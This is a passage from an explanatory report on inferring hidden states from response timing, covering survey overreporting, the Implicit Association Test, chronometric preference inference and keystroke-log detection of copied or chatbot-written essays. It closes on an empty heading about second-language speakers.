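Researchers often want to know how many people voted or had an abortion, and they can correct the estimate without identifying who answered falsely. *ANES Overestimates Voter Turnout* summarises research on the 2012 American National Election Study, whose face-to-face interviews put turnout at least 13 percentage points too high. False claims of voting accounted for six of those points, and the rest of the error had other causes. Surveys can also overestimate turnout because, for instance, voters are more willing to take part.

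Response times could contribute to such estimates if researchers first compared them with voting records in a similar survey. Judging an individual is much harder. Suppose 1,000 people say they voted and 100 of them did not. If an analyst using response times were right about 60% of the time, as they would be when comparing strangers in the laboratory, they would flag 60 overreporters and 360 real voters, so only 14% of the flags would be correct. Even this is optimistic, because the survey provides only one answer from each person.

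Deleting every flagged respondent would not improve the survey much either. It would remove 420 people and raise the share of real voters among those claiming to have voted only from 90% to 93%. Andreadis notes that older and less educated people generally take longer to answer, so the deletions would remove them disproportionately and leave the sample less representative of the public.

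## The Implicit Association Test and attitudes people do not state

The Implicit Association Test tries to measure an attitude without asking about it, whereas survey researchers start from an answer and check whether its timing makes it less believable. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced the test in 1998 with a comparison of flowers and insects, and it later became best known as a measure of racial bias. The autobiographical test used in lie detection is adapted from it.

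The manager who says and believes that she has no preference between older and younger job applicants could take a version of the test about age.

### Seven blocks of sorting

The manager presses a left or right key to sort faces and words that appear one at a time. The faces are young or old, and the words are good ("joyful") or bad ("awful"). The table follows the standard procedure in Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*.

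| Block | Items | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faces | Young | Old | 20 |
| 2 | Words | Good | Bad | 20 |
| 3 | Faces and words in turn | Young or good | Old or bad | 20 |
| 4 | Faces and words in turn | Young or good | Old or bad | 40 |
| 5 | Faces | Old | Young | 30 |
| 6 | Faces and words in turn | Old or good | Young or bad | 20 |
| 7 | Faces and words in turn | Old or good | Young or bad | 40 |

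If the manager associates youth with good things, she should sort faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7. Half the participants usually get the two pairings in the opposite order, because the order can affect the result. When someone presses the wrong key, the clock normally runs until they press the right one, so mistakes also lengthen the recorded time.

### Computing the D score

The analyst discards blocks 1, 2 and 5, along with any response that took more than 10 seconds. The analyst also excludes anyone who answered more than 10% of the remaining trials in under 300 milliseconds, since such people are pressing keys without sorting. The score, *D*, is the average of two fractions:

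- (average time in block 6 − average time in block 3) ÷ standard deviation of all times in those two blocks
- (average time in block 7 − average time in block 4) ÷ standard deviation of all times in those two blocks

Here is a simplified calculation for the manager, with four invented times per block.

| Block | Pairing | Response times (ms) | Average (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Young with good | 600, 700, 800, 1,100 | 800 |
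| 6 | Old with good | 650, 800, 950, 1,200 | 900 |
| 4 | Young with good | 600, 650, 750, 1,000 | 750 |
| 7 | Old with good | 650, 750, 850, 1,150 | 850 |

The standard deviation is 215 milliseconds for blocks 3 and 6 and 191 for blocks 4 and 7. The two fractions are therefore 100 ÷ 215 = 0.46 and 100 ÷ 191 = 0.52, and the manager's *D* is about 0.49.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from getting extreme scores just because they respond slowly. If the manager took twice as long over every item, her *D* would still be 0.49. The score resembles the effect size *d*, but its standard deviation comes from one person's response times.

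### What the score is meant to measure

The manager's positive score means she sorted faster when "young" shared a key with "good". Researchers interpret this as a stronger association between the two. Some take "implicit" to mean that the association is automatic or unconscious. Greenwald and colleagues recommend using it to mean only that the test measures the association indirectly.

A gap between the score and what the manager says about herself is not evidence that she is lying. She makes no claim during the test, and Project Implicit (2025), the organisation behind the public version, points out that people don't have to agree with a pairing to follow the sorting instructions. She could get a *D* of 0.49 because she picked up the association from films and advertisements, even if she rejects it whenever she thinks about an applicant, or because she prefers younger applicants and is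 hiding it.

The materials can also affect the score. Greenwald and colleagues warn that people sort unfamiliar or ambiguous items slowly, which can make a category look disliked. In one experiment they cite, the results changed when the "flowers" included poison ivy and nettles and the "insects" included butterflies, instead of more typical examples. If the photographs of older people were harder to classify, the manager could appear to have a bias against older people.

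Researchers also disagree about which score represents no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that on the race test this point lies about half a standard deviation above zero, so the usual scoring overestimates the share of people who favour white people by about 30%. Defenders reply with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 people that estimated the neutral point from predicted relations among sets of three tests. The estimate was −0.005 on the *D* scale, almost exactly zero, which supports the usual scoring if the theory behind the predictions is correct.

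### Do scores predict behaviour?

Researchers check whether scores matter outside the test by comparing them with behaviour, such as how far someone sits from a Black person or whether a personnel manager discriminates against obese applicants. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) pooled 122 reports on many subjects and found an average correlation of 0.274 between scores and measures of behaviour, judgement and physical reactions. The average correlation for self-reports was higher, at 0.361, but it varied more and was weaker on socially sensitive topics.

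Later reviews of discrimination found weaker relations. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covered race and ethnicity. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) included any social group and had 36,071 participants.

The last column of the table converts each correlation into how often a simple guess would be right. An analyst sees only whether a person's score is in the upper or lower half, and guesses which half the person's behaviour falls in. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The conversion assumes that scores and behaviour both follow bell curves.

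| Meta-analysis | Average correlation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, all subjects | 0.27 | 59% |
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, Black–white race only | 0.24 | 58% |
| Oswald and colleagues | 0.15 | 55% |
| Kurdi and colleagues | 0.10 | 53% |

In a reply to their critics, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) attribute the gap between 0.24 and 0.15 mainly to which results each review counted. The 2009 review included only results for which theory predicted a correlation or the reviewers expected a positive one. Selecting results this way is reasonable for testing a theory, but it can also raise the average. The lowest figure, 0.10, is harder to attribute to selection by hostile reviewers, because Greenwald and Banaji co-wrote that review.

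### The case for the test

Defenders argue that the average correlation of 0.10 combines good and bad studies. Kurdi and colleagues identified 13 studies that made the link with behaviour their main question, used a standard test or a close variant, and contrasted true opposites such as "fat" and "thin". These studies also compared behaviour towards two groups and measured an attitude closely related to that behaviour. Their average correlation was 0.37, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.54, while the six studies that did worst on these criteria averaged 0.02. Kurdi and colleagues also acknowledge that some researchers may have presented the link as their main question only after finding it.

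The scores also seem to add information to self-reports. When Kurdi and colleagues analyzed both together and adjusted for measurement error, the test's unique contribution was 0.14 and that of self-reports was 0.11. They call this result tentative because only 20% of the studies reported how consistent their implicit measure was, and they had to fill in the missing values. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the overall relation, since unpublished studies had a higher average correlation (0.15) than published ones (0.09).

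Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek add that small effects can do substantial harm when they accumulate over many people or decisions. If a million people each made one hiring decision, and half of the decisions counted as unfavourable to older applicants, a correlation of 0.10 between test scores and decisions would mean that the higher-scoring half of people made about 266,000 of the unfavourable decisions and the other half about 234,000. Nobody could tell which decisions made up the difference of 32,000, but it would matter to the applicants.

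### The case against it

Replication Index, a research blog critical of the test, objects that this argument treats a correlation as an effect. If people in some workplaces hear more disparaging talk about age and also hire fewer older applicants, their scores and hiring decisions will be correlated even if the association the test measures causes none of those decisions.

Critics also doubt that the scores are very informative about particular people. Oswald and colleagues concluded that the test offers "little insight into who will discriminate against whom" and no more than explicit measures do, according to Replication Index's *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT* (2019). The later estimate of 0.14 against 0.11 is compatible with the first conclusion but counts against the second, since it suggests that the test adds some information that explicit measures don't provide.

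Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) argues that the test agrees poorly with other implicit measures, and that statistical models with a single attitude often fit the data as well as models with separate implicit and explicit attitudes. If so, the test may be a noisy measure of the attitude people already report rather than a measure of a second, hidden one.

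Psychologists remain divided over the test. In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, Inzlicht discusses a recent critique of implicit measures by Corneille and Gawronski and writes that he doesn't see how the field can recover. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* (2026) is milder, describing the test's ability to predict discrimination as modest and adding that small effects may still have serious social consequences.

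Much of the underlying evidence is poor. The median study reviewed by Kurdi and colleagues had 40 participants, too few to reliably detect a correlation smaller than about 0.43. The reviewers say that many of the studies should never have been undertaken.

If the association caused discrimination, reducing it should change how people behave. A 2019 meta-analysis by Forscher, Lai and colleagues suggested that behaviour may not change when scores do. An employer therefore can't assume that a training course has made hiring fairer because scores fell afterwards. The course may not even have caused the fall. Greenwald and colleagues warn researchers not to mistake a smaller score on a second test for an effect of treatment. A comparison group that takes the test twice without the training would help show whether the course lowered scores, but records of hiring decisions would be better evidence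 of whether hiring became fairer.

### Why one score cannot label one person

The same person's scores vary considerably from one test to the next. Greenwald and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.50 between a first and second test, based on 58 studies. Agreement among responses within one sitting is much higher, at 0.80 in 257 studies. The difference suggests that a score partly reflects something about the occasion that stays steady during one sitting but changes by the next.

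Suppose the manager scores one standard deviation above average. With a retest correlation of 0.50, her expected score next time is half a standard deviation above average. If scores follow a bell curve, she has about a 28% chance of scoring below average on the retest. A company that labelled her biased after the first test could then have reason to call her less biased than most people.

Group averages are much more stable than individual scores, because random ups and downs largely cancel out. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 across people, a retest correlation of 0.50 implies that the unstable part of one person's score has a standard deviation of about 0.71. In the average of 400 people, that shrinks to about 0.04. A researcher could detect a fairly small difference between two large groups even though each person's score is unreliable. Averaging does not remove errors that everyone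 shares, such as those caused by badly chosen photographs.

A test can show a strong effect in nearly everyone and still be bad at telling people apart. If everyone sorted between 90 and 110 milliseconds faster with one pairing than the other, the average effect would be clear, but a little noise would change how individuals ranked. *Are we capturing individual differences?* calls this the reliability paradox. Experimenters prefer tasks that produce similar effects in most participants, which leaves little difference between people to measure.

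Regional averages tend to correlate more strongly with outcomes than individual scores do. Kurdi and colleagues cite research that found more police use of lethal force against African Americans in US regions with higher average racial bias scores. They suggest that the scores may partly reflect residents' shared surroundings more than stable personal traits. A regional correlation does not show that the officers who used force had high scores, and regions also differ in poverty, crime and policing.

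The inventors' side agrees that a single score is not accurate enough to diagnose one person's attitude. The 2021 paper says this, and 19 of the 29 researchers who judged its recommendations had a record of supporting the test. The paper recommends repeating the test, as doctors repeat blood pressure readings. In one study, averages of eight tests per person over two years had a retest correlation of 0.89. The standard formula for combining measurements gives the same figure for eight tests and about 0.80 for four.

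Averaging repeated tests makes the score more stable but not more relevant to hiring. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, note that researchers have often hoped to use such measures to draw conclusions about individuals. An employer would need evidence that the averaged score is stable and that it predicts decisions about applicants.

### Faking a score

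The manager could fake her score by slowing down for whole blocks, as in the autobiographical version. If she added 100 milliseconds to every response in blocks 3 and 4, the averages for the two pairings would be equal and her *D* would fall from 0.49 to zero. If she added 200, she would appear to favour older people. The scoring rules would not exclude her, because they remove only responses over 10 seconds and people who answer implausibly fast.

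A 2011 paper on faking by Röhner, Schröder-Abé and Schütz summarizes its findings in its title, *Exaggeration is harder than understatement, but practice makes perfect!* Practice is a particular problem for repeated testing. Taking the test eight times would give a more stable score for an honest person, but it would also let a dishonest person practice faking seven times before the last test.

### Speed as a sign of a strong preference

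In lie detection, analysts treat a slow answer as a sign of conflict with the truth. Economists interpret a slow choice differently, as a sign of a weak preference. This interpretation draws on the chronometric effect, in which people identify the brighter of two lights faster when the difference in brightness is large, and choose between lotteries faster when they value one much more than the other.

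Response timing could help with an old problem in economics, which is that counting someone's choices doesn't show how strong each preference was. Suppose a person chooses coffee over tea on 60 days out of 100, preferring coffee by one point on each of those days and tea by three points on each of the other 40. They choose coffee more often, but on average they prefer tea by 0.6 points.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can sometimes settle the question. They require that **the larger the difference in value a person feels at the moment of choosing, in either direction, the faster the person chooses**. The economist does not need to know how much faster. If the condition holds, the person on average likes coffee at least as much as tea whenever:

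*F*(tea, *t*) ≤ *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × *F*(coffee, *t*) for every time *t*

Here *p* is the share of choices that went to coffee, and *F*(tea, *t*) is the share of the tea choices that took no longer than *t*. Within any time limit the economist sets, however short, the person must have chosen coffee at least as often as tea. The invented figures below show how the economist can reach different conclusions about two people who made the same choices.

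| Choices made within | Anna, coffee | Anna, tea | Ben, coffee | Ben, tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 seconds | 45 | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| 3 seconds | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

For both people, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. At one second, Anna's share of tea choices is 5 ÷ 40 = 0.125, below the limit of 1.5 × 20 ÷ 60 = 0.5. If the inequality also holds at all other times, the economist can conclude that she prefers coffee. Ben's share is 25 ÷ 40 = 0.625, above his limit of 1.5 × 5 ÷ 60 = 0.125. His quick tea choices suggest that he sometimes wants tea very much, so the economist can't conclude that he prefers coffee. These choices also don't prove that he prefers tea on average.

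Response times can also help predict a choice nobody has observed. If Anna slowly chooses a pear over an apple, but quickly chooses a pear over a banana, she likes the apple nearly as much as the pear and probably prefers the apple to the banana. If her choices vary from day to day, this inference also requires assuming that her tastes fluctuate symmetrically around their average.

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024, revised June 2026) extends the approach to other hidden quantities. For example, it uses response times to predict which groups a new policy will influence most. People who are nearly indifferent choose slowly and are easier to sway, so a group with many slow choosers should respond more. Data from an existing set of experiments confirmed most of these predictions.

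### Happiness in a survey

*Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) looked for the chronometric effect in an online survey of about 8,000 people. The survey asked about happiness, trust, political attitudes and other subjects, then had people refine their answers. For example, someone who chose "rather happy" then chose between "very happy" and "moderately happy". In all 28 comparisons, people who later gave the more extreme answer had answered the first question faster, and the difference was statistically significant in 25.

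They then used the times to compare groups. Suppose that, at every point in time, a larger share of richer people than poorer people has answered "happy", and a smaller share has answered "unhappy". The researcher can conclude that the richer group is happier, without assuming that happiness follows a bell curve. With two answer options, the method could rank the groups' averages in every comparison on risk-taking and on satisfaction with work and social life. It often could not rank them on patience, and results for overall happiness were mixed.

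These conclusions are about groups. According to the paper's appendix, whether people went on to give the more extreme answer explained only about 0.5% of the variation in their response times. A researcher therefore learns almost nothing about one person's happiness from a slow answer of "rather happy".

The condition fails when a survey adds a middle option. People who hesitate between "unhappy" and "neither" answer slowly, and so do people who hesitate between "neither" and "happy". A slow answer of "neither" could therefore come from someone close to either side. In the three-option version of the survey, Liu and Netzer could not rank any of the groups. They suggest that surveys that record response times may do better with only two options, although most attitude surveys offer more.

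Differences in general speed can also mislead. If older people read more slowly, they may seem to hold weaker opinions. Liu and Netzer corrected for this by comparing each person's response times with the time that person took to state their marital status, which involves little uncertainty. The method can tolerate the remaining random differences in speed, but a difference that affects only some questions or groups could still distort the comparison.

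The condition also fails when people answer quickly for reasons unrelated to the strength of their opinion. *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys* reports a German telephone survey in which about 60% of fast respondents agreed with "I like abstract thinking". In another group, which heard "I do not like abstract thinking", only 31% of fast respondents disagreed, although disagreeing expresses the same liking. Many fast respondents seem to have agreed with whatever they heard. Among slow respondents, 30% agreed with the first statement and 47% disagreed with the second. An economist who took quick agreement for strong conviction would have reached opposite conclusions about whether people like abstract thinking, depending on the wording.

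## Writing logs as evidence that a text is not the writer's own

Schools and testing companies use keystroke logs to check whether the person who typed an essay also composed it, which is a narrower question than whether someone is lying or prejudiced. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2024) of Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL English test, explain in *AutoESD* that test takers often submit text somebody else prepared. A testing company can find shared essays by comparing submissions, but a chatbot can write a new essay for every student. Blocking pasting doesn't stop a student from reading the chatbot's answer on a phone and typing it in. Survey researchers who block pasting to keep out AI-written answers have the same problem.

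Detecting that a text is not the writer's own is easier than detecting lies because the analyst has to infer only what the writer was doing, not why. The results are correspondingly better.

### How composing differs from copying

Before the release of ChatGPT, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 people on Mechanical Turk to write an argumentative essay in 30 minutes (*Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, 2024). They then paid other workers to copy 500 of the better essays word for word.

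| Average | Composing | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (gaps over 0.2 s) | 1.65 s | 0.75 s |
| Pause before a sentence | 12.7 s | 3.9 s |
| Number of pauses within words | 409 | 765 |
| Burst of typing between revisions | 6.3 s | 12.2 s |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Share of typed text that remains in the essay | 82% | 95% |

People composing their own text pause before a sentence to decide what to say, and go back to change earlier sentences. People copying a text already have the words, so they type in longer bursts and revise little. They also pause more often inside words, which Crossley and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory.

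A classifier trained on 70% of the essays identified 99% of the rest correctly. It flagged two honest writers out of about 150 according to the paper's text, and one according to its table. The text describes two fluent writers who made zero and three insertions, and one of them deleted nothing. They may have planned each sentence before typing it. Crossley and colleagues also consider that the two may have used an early AI model, so the ground truth is slightly uncertain even in this experiment.

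The 99% is probably too high for a classroom, because the copiers had no reason to disguise their copying. The copiers and composers were also different workers, hired at different times. An ETS experiment described in Hao (2022), *Using Data Analytics and AI to Support Test Security of Remotely Proctored Tests*, avoids the second problem because each of its 201 eighth-graders did both tasks, retyping an article about *Huckleberry Finn* and writing an essay about junk food. The best classifiers told the two tasks apart with 97.4% accuracy. Shorter texts seem to be harder to classify. Accuracy was only 78% in an earlier study of 36 people, cited by Crossley and colleagues, that compared a copied fable of 652 characters with emails of similar length.

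### Copying and rewording a chatbot's answer

In *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Kundu, Mehta and colleagues had 40 students answer questions alone and then with ChatGPT's help. They adapted TypeNet, a program that recognises people by their typing, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Its accuracy was 75% to 86% when the training and test data came from similar conditions. When the writers, keyboards, topics or datasets differed between training and testing, accuracy ranged from 52%, barely better than chance, to 81%.

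Some of the same researchers extended this work in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). They added 90 people, mostly students, who used a chatbot but had to reword its answers before typing them. They also tried two other classifiers, LightGBM and CatBoost, which use averages over 1,000 keystrokes and combine timing with features of the text such as the number of spelling mistakes.

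The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of copied texts that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, but one that flagged every text would score 67% on a sample where half the texts were copied.

| Test | LightGBM | CatBoost | TypeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same writers in training and test, all data | 97.5% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| New writers, all data | 97.0% | 97.2% | 68.5% |
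| New topic | 80–82% | 81–82% | 67–76% |
| Typing out a chatbot's answer | 90.9% | 90.3% | 82.2% |
| Rewording a chatbot's answer | 76.4% | 75.7% | 86.9% |
| Trained on ordinary copying, tested on chatbot use | 72.0% | 71.6% | 71.1% |

LightGBM and CatBoost did almost as well on new writers as on familiar ones, so a school might not need to record each student in advance. But the scores of around 97% come from four datasets combined, and the two largest contain no chatbot text. In one, 157 people retyped a speech by Steve Jobs. The other is the collection of restaurant reviews and opinion essays from the earlier research on fake reviews, in which 196 writers copied out their own texts.

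The last row is closer to what a school would face if students cheated in a way that was missing from the classifier's training data. LightGBM and CatBoost each had one error rate of about 90% or more and another below 5%, so each put nearly every text in one category. Their F1 scores of about 72% do not show this failure.

Mehta and colleagues also tested how well people and programs could judge the finished text without the typing record. Forty-four people from university campuses, including 14 with expertise in AI, each judged 40 samples. The experts scored 45.5% and the others 42.6%, with no reliable difference between them. DetectGPT, a program that looks for statistical signs of AI authorship, correctly classified between 43% and 56% of the chatbot data. Llama 3.3, a general-purpose language model, scored from 5% to 83%, depending on the task, the examples in its instructions and whether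 the researchers had first corrected the spelling and formatting.

This comparison does not show that keystroke analysis outperforms text detectors in general, because DetectGPT relied on a small, older language model. In *Test Security in Remote Testing Age*, ETS researchers separated ChatGPT essays from human ones almost perfectly by measuring how predictable the wording was. Their essays averaged 400 to 600 words, and they warn that enough human editing would defeat the method. Rewording a chatbot's text makes both kinds of detection harder because it changes the text and requires the student to do some composing.

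### Faking the signs of composition

A student who knows about the log could pause now and then while copying, or delete a few words for show. Mehta and colleagues list this as a likely tactic, but they instead tested keystroke logs that software had forged for chatbot text. The software drew realistic times for each key from earlier typing and inserted backspaces at random.

LightGBM and CatBoost accepted between 93% and 97% of the forged logs as genuine, while TypeNet accepted none. After the researchers added forged logs to the training data, LightGBM and CatBoost detected all of them too. But this trained them to detect logs from one forging program, and they might still miss logs from another. The experiment also doesn't show how well a student could fake a log by hand.

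Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, proposes a signal that should be harder to fake, the correlation between the complexity of each piece of text and the length of the pause before it. People who are composing tend to pause longer before difficult passages because they are still working out what to write. The correlation is typically 0.35 to 0.55 when people compose and below 0.15 when they copy. Random pauses would not raise it, so a cheat would have to pause longer before the more complex passages. Condrey's company, Writerslogic, works on authorship verification.

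Condrey estimates that memorising a 1,500-word text and rehearsing suitable pauses would take 30 to 60 minutes, about as long as writing it honestly. No experiment has tested this estimate on people trying to cheat, and a program that marked where to pause could shorten the preparation.

A classifier tested on data from 4,971 writers, with four kinds of simulated cheating, had an area under the curve of 0.83. If its scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, the best cut-off would correctly classify about 75% of honest writers and about 75% of cheats. The classifier used seven measures, and only one approximated the new correlation, so this result doesn't show how well the correlation works alone. The typical correlations for composing and copying also come from different datasets, and Condrey calls for an experiment in which the same people do both.

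### Errors in a high-stakes test

The Duolingo English Test gives people five minutes to type an answer at home, with pasting disabled. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's detector for copied typing. The detector uses the sequence and timing of key presses and whether each one adds text, deletes it or moves the cursor, but not which letter the person typed. The researchers trained and tested it on 12,000 responses from sessions in which proctors had confirmed outside help and 126,000 from sessions with no known violation.

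When set to flag 1% of the clean responses, the detector caught 41% of the copied ones. Simpler classifiers that used only averages and counts caught 11% to 13%, so much of the useful information is in the order of pauses and keystrokes. The detector's 41% is far lower than the 99% in the Mechanical Turk experiment, but it is a better guide to practice because these people were really cheating and the company had to limit false accusations.

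| Copiers among 10,000 test takers | Copiers flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 207 | 95 | 69% |
| 100 (1%) | 41 | 99 | 29% |

The proctors' decisions are imperfect ground truth. The proctors confirmed cheating partly from video and a separate AI detector, so the confirmed copiers may have been the most obvious ones. Some of the responses labeled clean may also contain copying that nobody noticed.

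False positives were not spread evenly across the world. The next table converts the published rates for each region.

| Region | Clean responses flagged |
|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 2.79% |
| Southern Asia | 1.49% |
| Western Asia | 0.50% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.49% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.32% |
| South-eastern Asia | 0.31% |
| Northern America | 0.23% |

The share of clean responses that escaped a flag ranged from 97.21% in Eastern Asia to 99.77% in Northern America, and Niu and colleagues describe the regional differences as small. But a clean response was about twelve times as likely to be flagged in Eastern Asia as in Northern America. Differences in how honest people type could explain the gap, and so could undetected copying, at least in part, if it was more common in some regions. The published figures can't separate the two causes.

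ETS researchers also studied fairness in large writing assessments, using detectors that *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* describes as more than 90% accurate. According to Condrey, their 2024 study found negligible differences between demographic groups overall and a small gender difference in who was misclassified. This is encouraging, but Duolingo's figures show why a company should also publish each group's false-positive rate at the threshold it uses. Differences that look negligible in overall accuracy can be large among the few people who face an accusation.

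Duolingo requires a human proctor to review each flag. Belzak, Niu and Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, tested this safeguard by attaching fake copying alerts to 170 sessions that had already passed review. Proctors, who didn't know about the experiment, rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. The original guidelines let them count irregular typing as support for an alert that was based on typing. Duolingo then removed that criterion and told proctors to reject an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour on the video. In a second experiment with 170 different sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

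| Test takers | Fake alerts rejected, original guidelines | Fake alerts rejected, revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Western (American, Canadian and French) | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Each group had only 15 to 30 people per experiment, so these percentages are imprecise. Even so, the gap between Chinese and Western test takers under the original guidelines was too large to attribute to chance. The experiments took place months apart, so the new guidelines may not account for the whole improvement. Proctors also became slightly more likely to reject real alerts (13%, up from 9%), and Belzak and colleagues can't tell whether those test takers had cheated.

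If proctors treated real false alarms the way they treated the fake ones, they would uphold about 28 of the 95 flags against honest people in the first row of the table for 10,000 test takers. Under the original guidelines, they would have upheld about 48.

### From a copied text to an accusation

A log can provide good evidence that someone typed out an existing text, but it doesn't identify who wrote that text. In the fake-review data, for example, Mehta and colleagues used people copying their own work as examples of "assisted" writing. A student could trigger the same flag by typing up an essay drafted on paper, or by retyping one written in another program because the school's website blocks pasting.

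Other honest ways of writing leave too little typing to analyse. A person who dictates produces few key presses, while word prediction and autocorrect insert letters the person never typed. In the study by Mehta and colleagues, students who reworded chatbot answers had to switch off autocorrect, grammar tools and browser extensions, so the study's error rates do not cover people who depend on such software. Condrey lists dictation and screen readers among the cases that need separate testing or another way to verify authorship.

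Even proof that a chatbot wrote the text would not show that the student meant to deceive. The student may have misunderstood the rules, or the teacher may have allowed AI for that assignment. A log full of pauses and revisions also doesn't show that the ideas are the student's own, because a student can ask a chatbot for an argument and then write it up alone.

*Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features in Longitudinal Student Writing* (2026) found that most features of middle-school students' typing varied widely from one task to the next, and only a few low-level timing measures were moderately stable. A school that compares each student with their own earlier essays could therefore still mistake a student's own work for someone else's. For example, a student who revises heavily in one essay and lightly in another may have found the second one easier.

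Personal baselines are more useful for detecting that somebody else did the typing. ETS found that a writer's typical gap between keystrokes within words had a correlation of 0.95 across two test essays. Duolingo uses similar measures, along with mouse movements, to look for hired helpers who take its test for many customers. Its system recognised 89% of pairs of sessions by the same person while wrongly linking 1% of pairs by different people. However, the researchers tested it on ordinary people who had taken the test twice, and a professional helper might deliberately vary their typing.

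Logs may also help students who face a false accusation. GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, advises students to record their work with a tool such as its own Writing Replay. The company has an interest in this advice, but one case offers some support for it. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes a law student accused of using AI to write a legal brief. The school dismissed the case based on her extensive documentation from eight weeks of work and her instructor's feedback. The account comes from her adviser and does not mention a keystroke log.

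The reasoning behind the advice is stronger than the evidence for it. A student who copied a finished essay would be unlikely to leave hours of false starts and rewritten paragraphs, so a detailed history can be good evidence of innocence. A missing history is much weaker evidence of guilt, because many honest students never record one. If schools came to expect a log, students who write on paper could find it harder to defend themselves.

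Writers can also use these records without anyone judging them. In *IRIS*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a text editor that infers from keystrokes when a writer was planning, drafting or reviewing, and highlights the passages the writer revised most. Fourteen creative writers tried it in a single session, and eleven used a revised version over several sessions. They looked up discarded wordings and compared the editor's account of how they had worked with their own understanding, which it sometimes confirmed and sometimes challenged.

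A teacher who receives a flag could use the log in a similar way, by asking the student to explain a paragraph that appeared without any revisions. A student who had typed it from a handwritten draft could then show the teacher the draft.

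## Whose timing is misread

A student who types up a handwritten draft looks suspicious because of how they worked on that essay. Old age, a second language, a disability or an unusual device can distort a person's timing in every log they leave. A timing rule can fail such a group in three ways:

- Its members answer more slowly whether or not they lie, so the rule flags more of the honest ones.
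- Lying slows them by a different amount, so the rule catches more or fewer of the liars.
- Nobody has tested the rule on them, so its error rates are unknown.

### One cut-off, seven age groups

Debey, De Schryver and colleagues (2015), in *From junior to senior Pinocchio*, gave the Sheffield Lie Test to visitors aged 6 to 77 at a science museum in Amsterdam. The visitors heard general knowledge questions in Dutch, such as "Can pigs fly?" Each person had to answer 60 questions truthfully and 60 with a lie. Response times were measured from the start of each recorded question, so they include the time spent listening.

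An analyst who calibrated a lie detector on the visitors aged 18 to 29 might flag anyone whose answers average more than 3,500 milliseconds. That cut-off would flag about 10% of honest young adults. The last two columns of the table show how it would perform at other ages, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming that people's average times are normally distributed within each age group.

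| Age | Truths | Lies | Honest people flagged | Liars flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | 3,703 ms | 3,838 ms | 72% | 81% |
| 9–12 | 3,331 ms | 3,463 ms | 31% | 46% |
| 13–17 | 3,163 ms | 3,301 ms | 13% | 27% |
| 18–29 | 3,100 ms | 3,246 ms | 10% | 26% |
| 30–44 | 3,229 ms | 3,507 ms | 15% | 51% |
| 45–59 | 3,277 ms | 3,584 ms | 21% | 59% |
| 60–77 | 3,527 ms | 3,859 ms | 53% | 82% |

The analyst would flag an honest person over 60 about twice as often as a young adult who was lying. The older visitors did not appear to be less honest in daily life, reporting an average of 1.6 lies in the previous 24 hours, compared with 1.9 for the young adults.

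A separate cut-off for each age group would help. With a cut-off of about 4,000 milliseconds for people over 60, the analyst would flag 10% of the honest people and 37% of the liars in that group. But the analyst would have to know everyone's age, and people who are slow for their age would still receive most of the false flags.

The delay caused by lying also changed with age, from 146 milliseconds in young adults to 332 in people over 60. Children aged 6 to 8 had a delay of 135 milliseconds, close to the young adults', but lying raised their error rate by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for young adults. Debey and colleagues link these changes to the ability to hold back a response, which they measured by asking people to cancel a key press when they heard a tone. The evidence for this link is weaker in people over 60. Their delay for lies was more than twice as long as the young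 adults', but the time they needed to stop a key press, 215 milliseconds, was not reliably different from the young adults' 196.

The table also leaves out many of the people who struggled with the test. The final analysis included 79 of the 83 young adults who filled in the accompanying questionnaire, but only 51 of the 61 people over 60 and 62 of the 102 youngest children. Most of the people excluded for their test results had made too many errors or given too few usable answers.

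### Telling the truth in a second language

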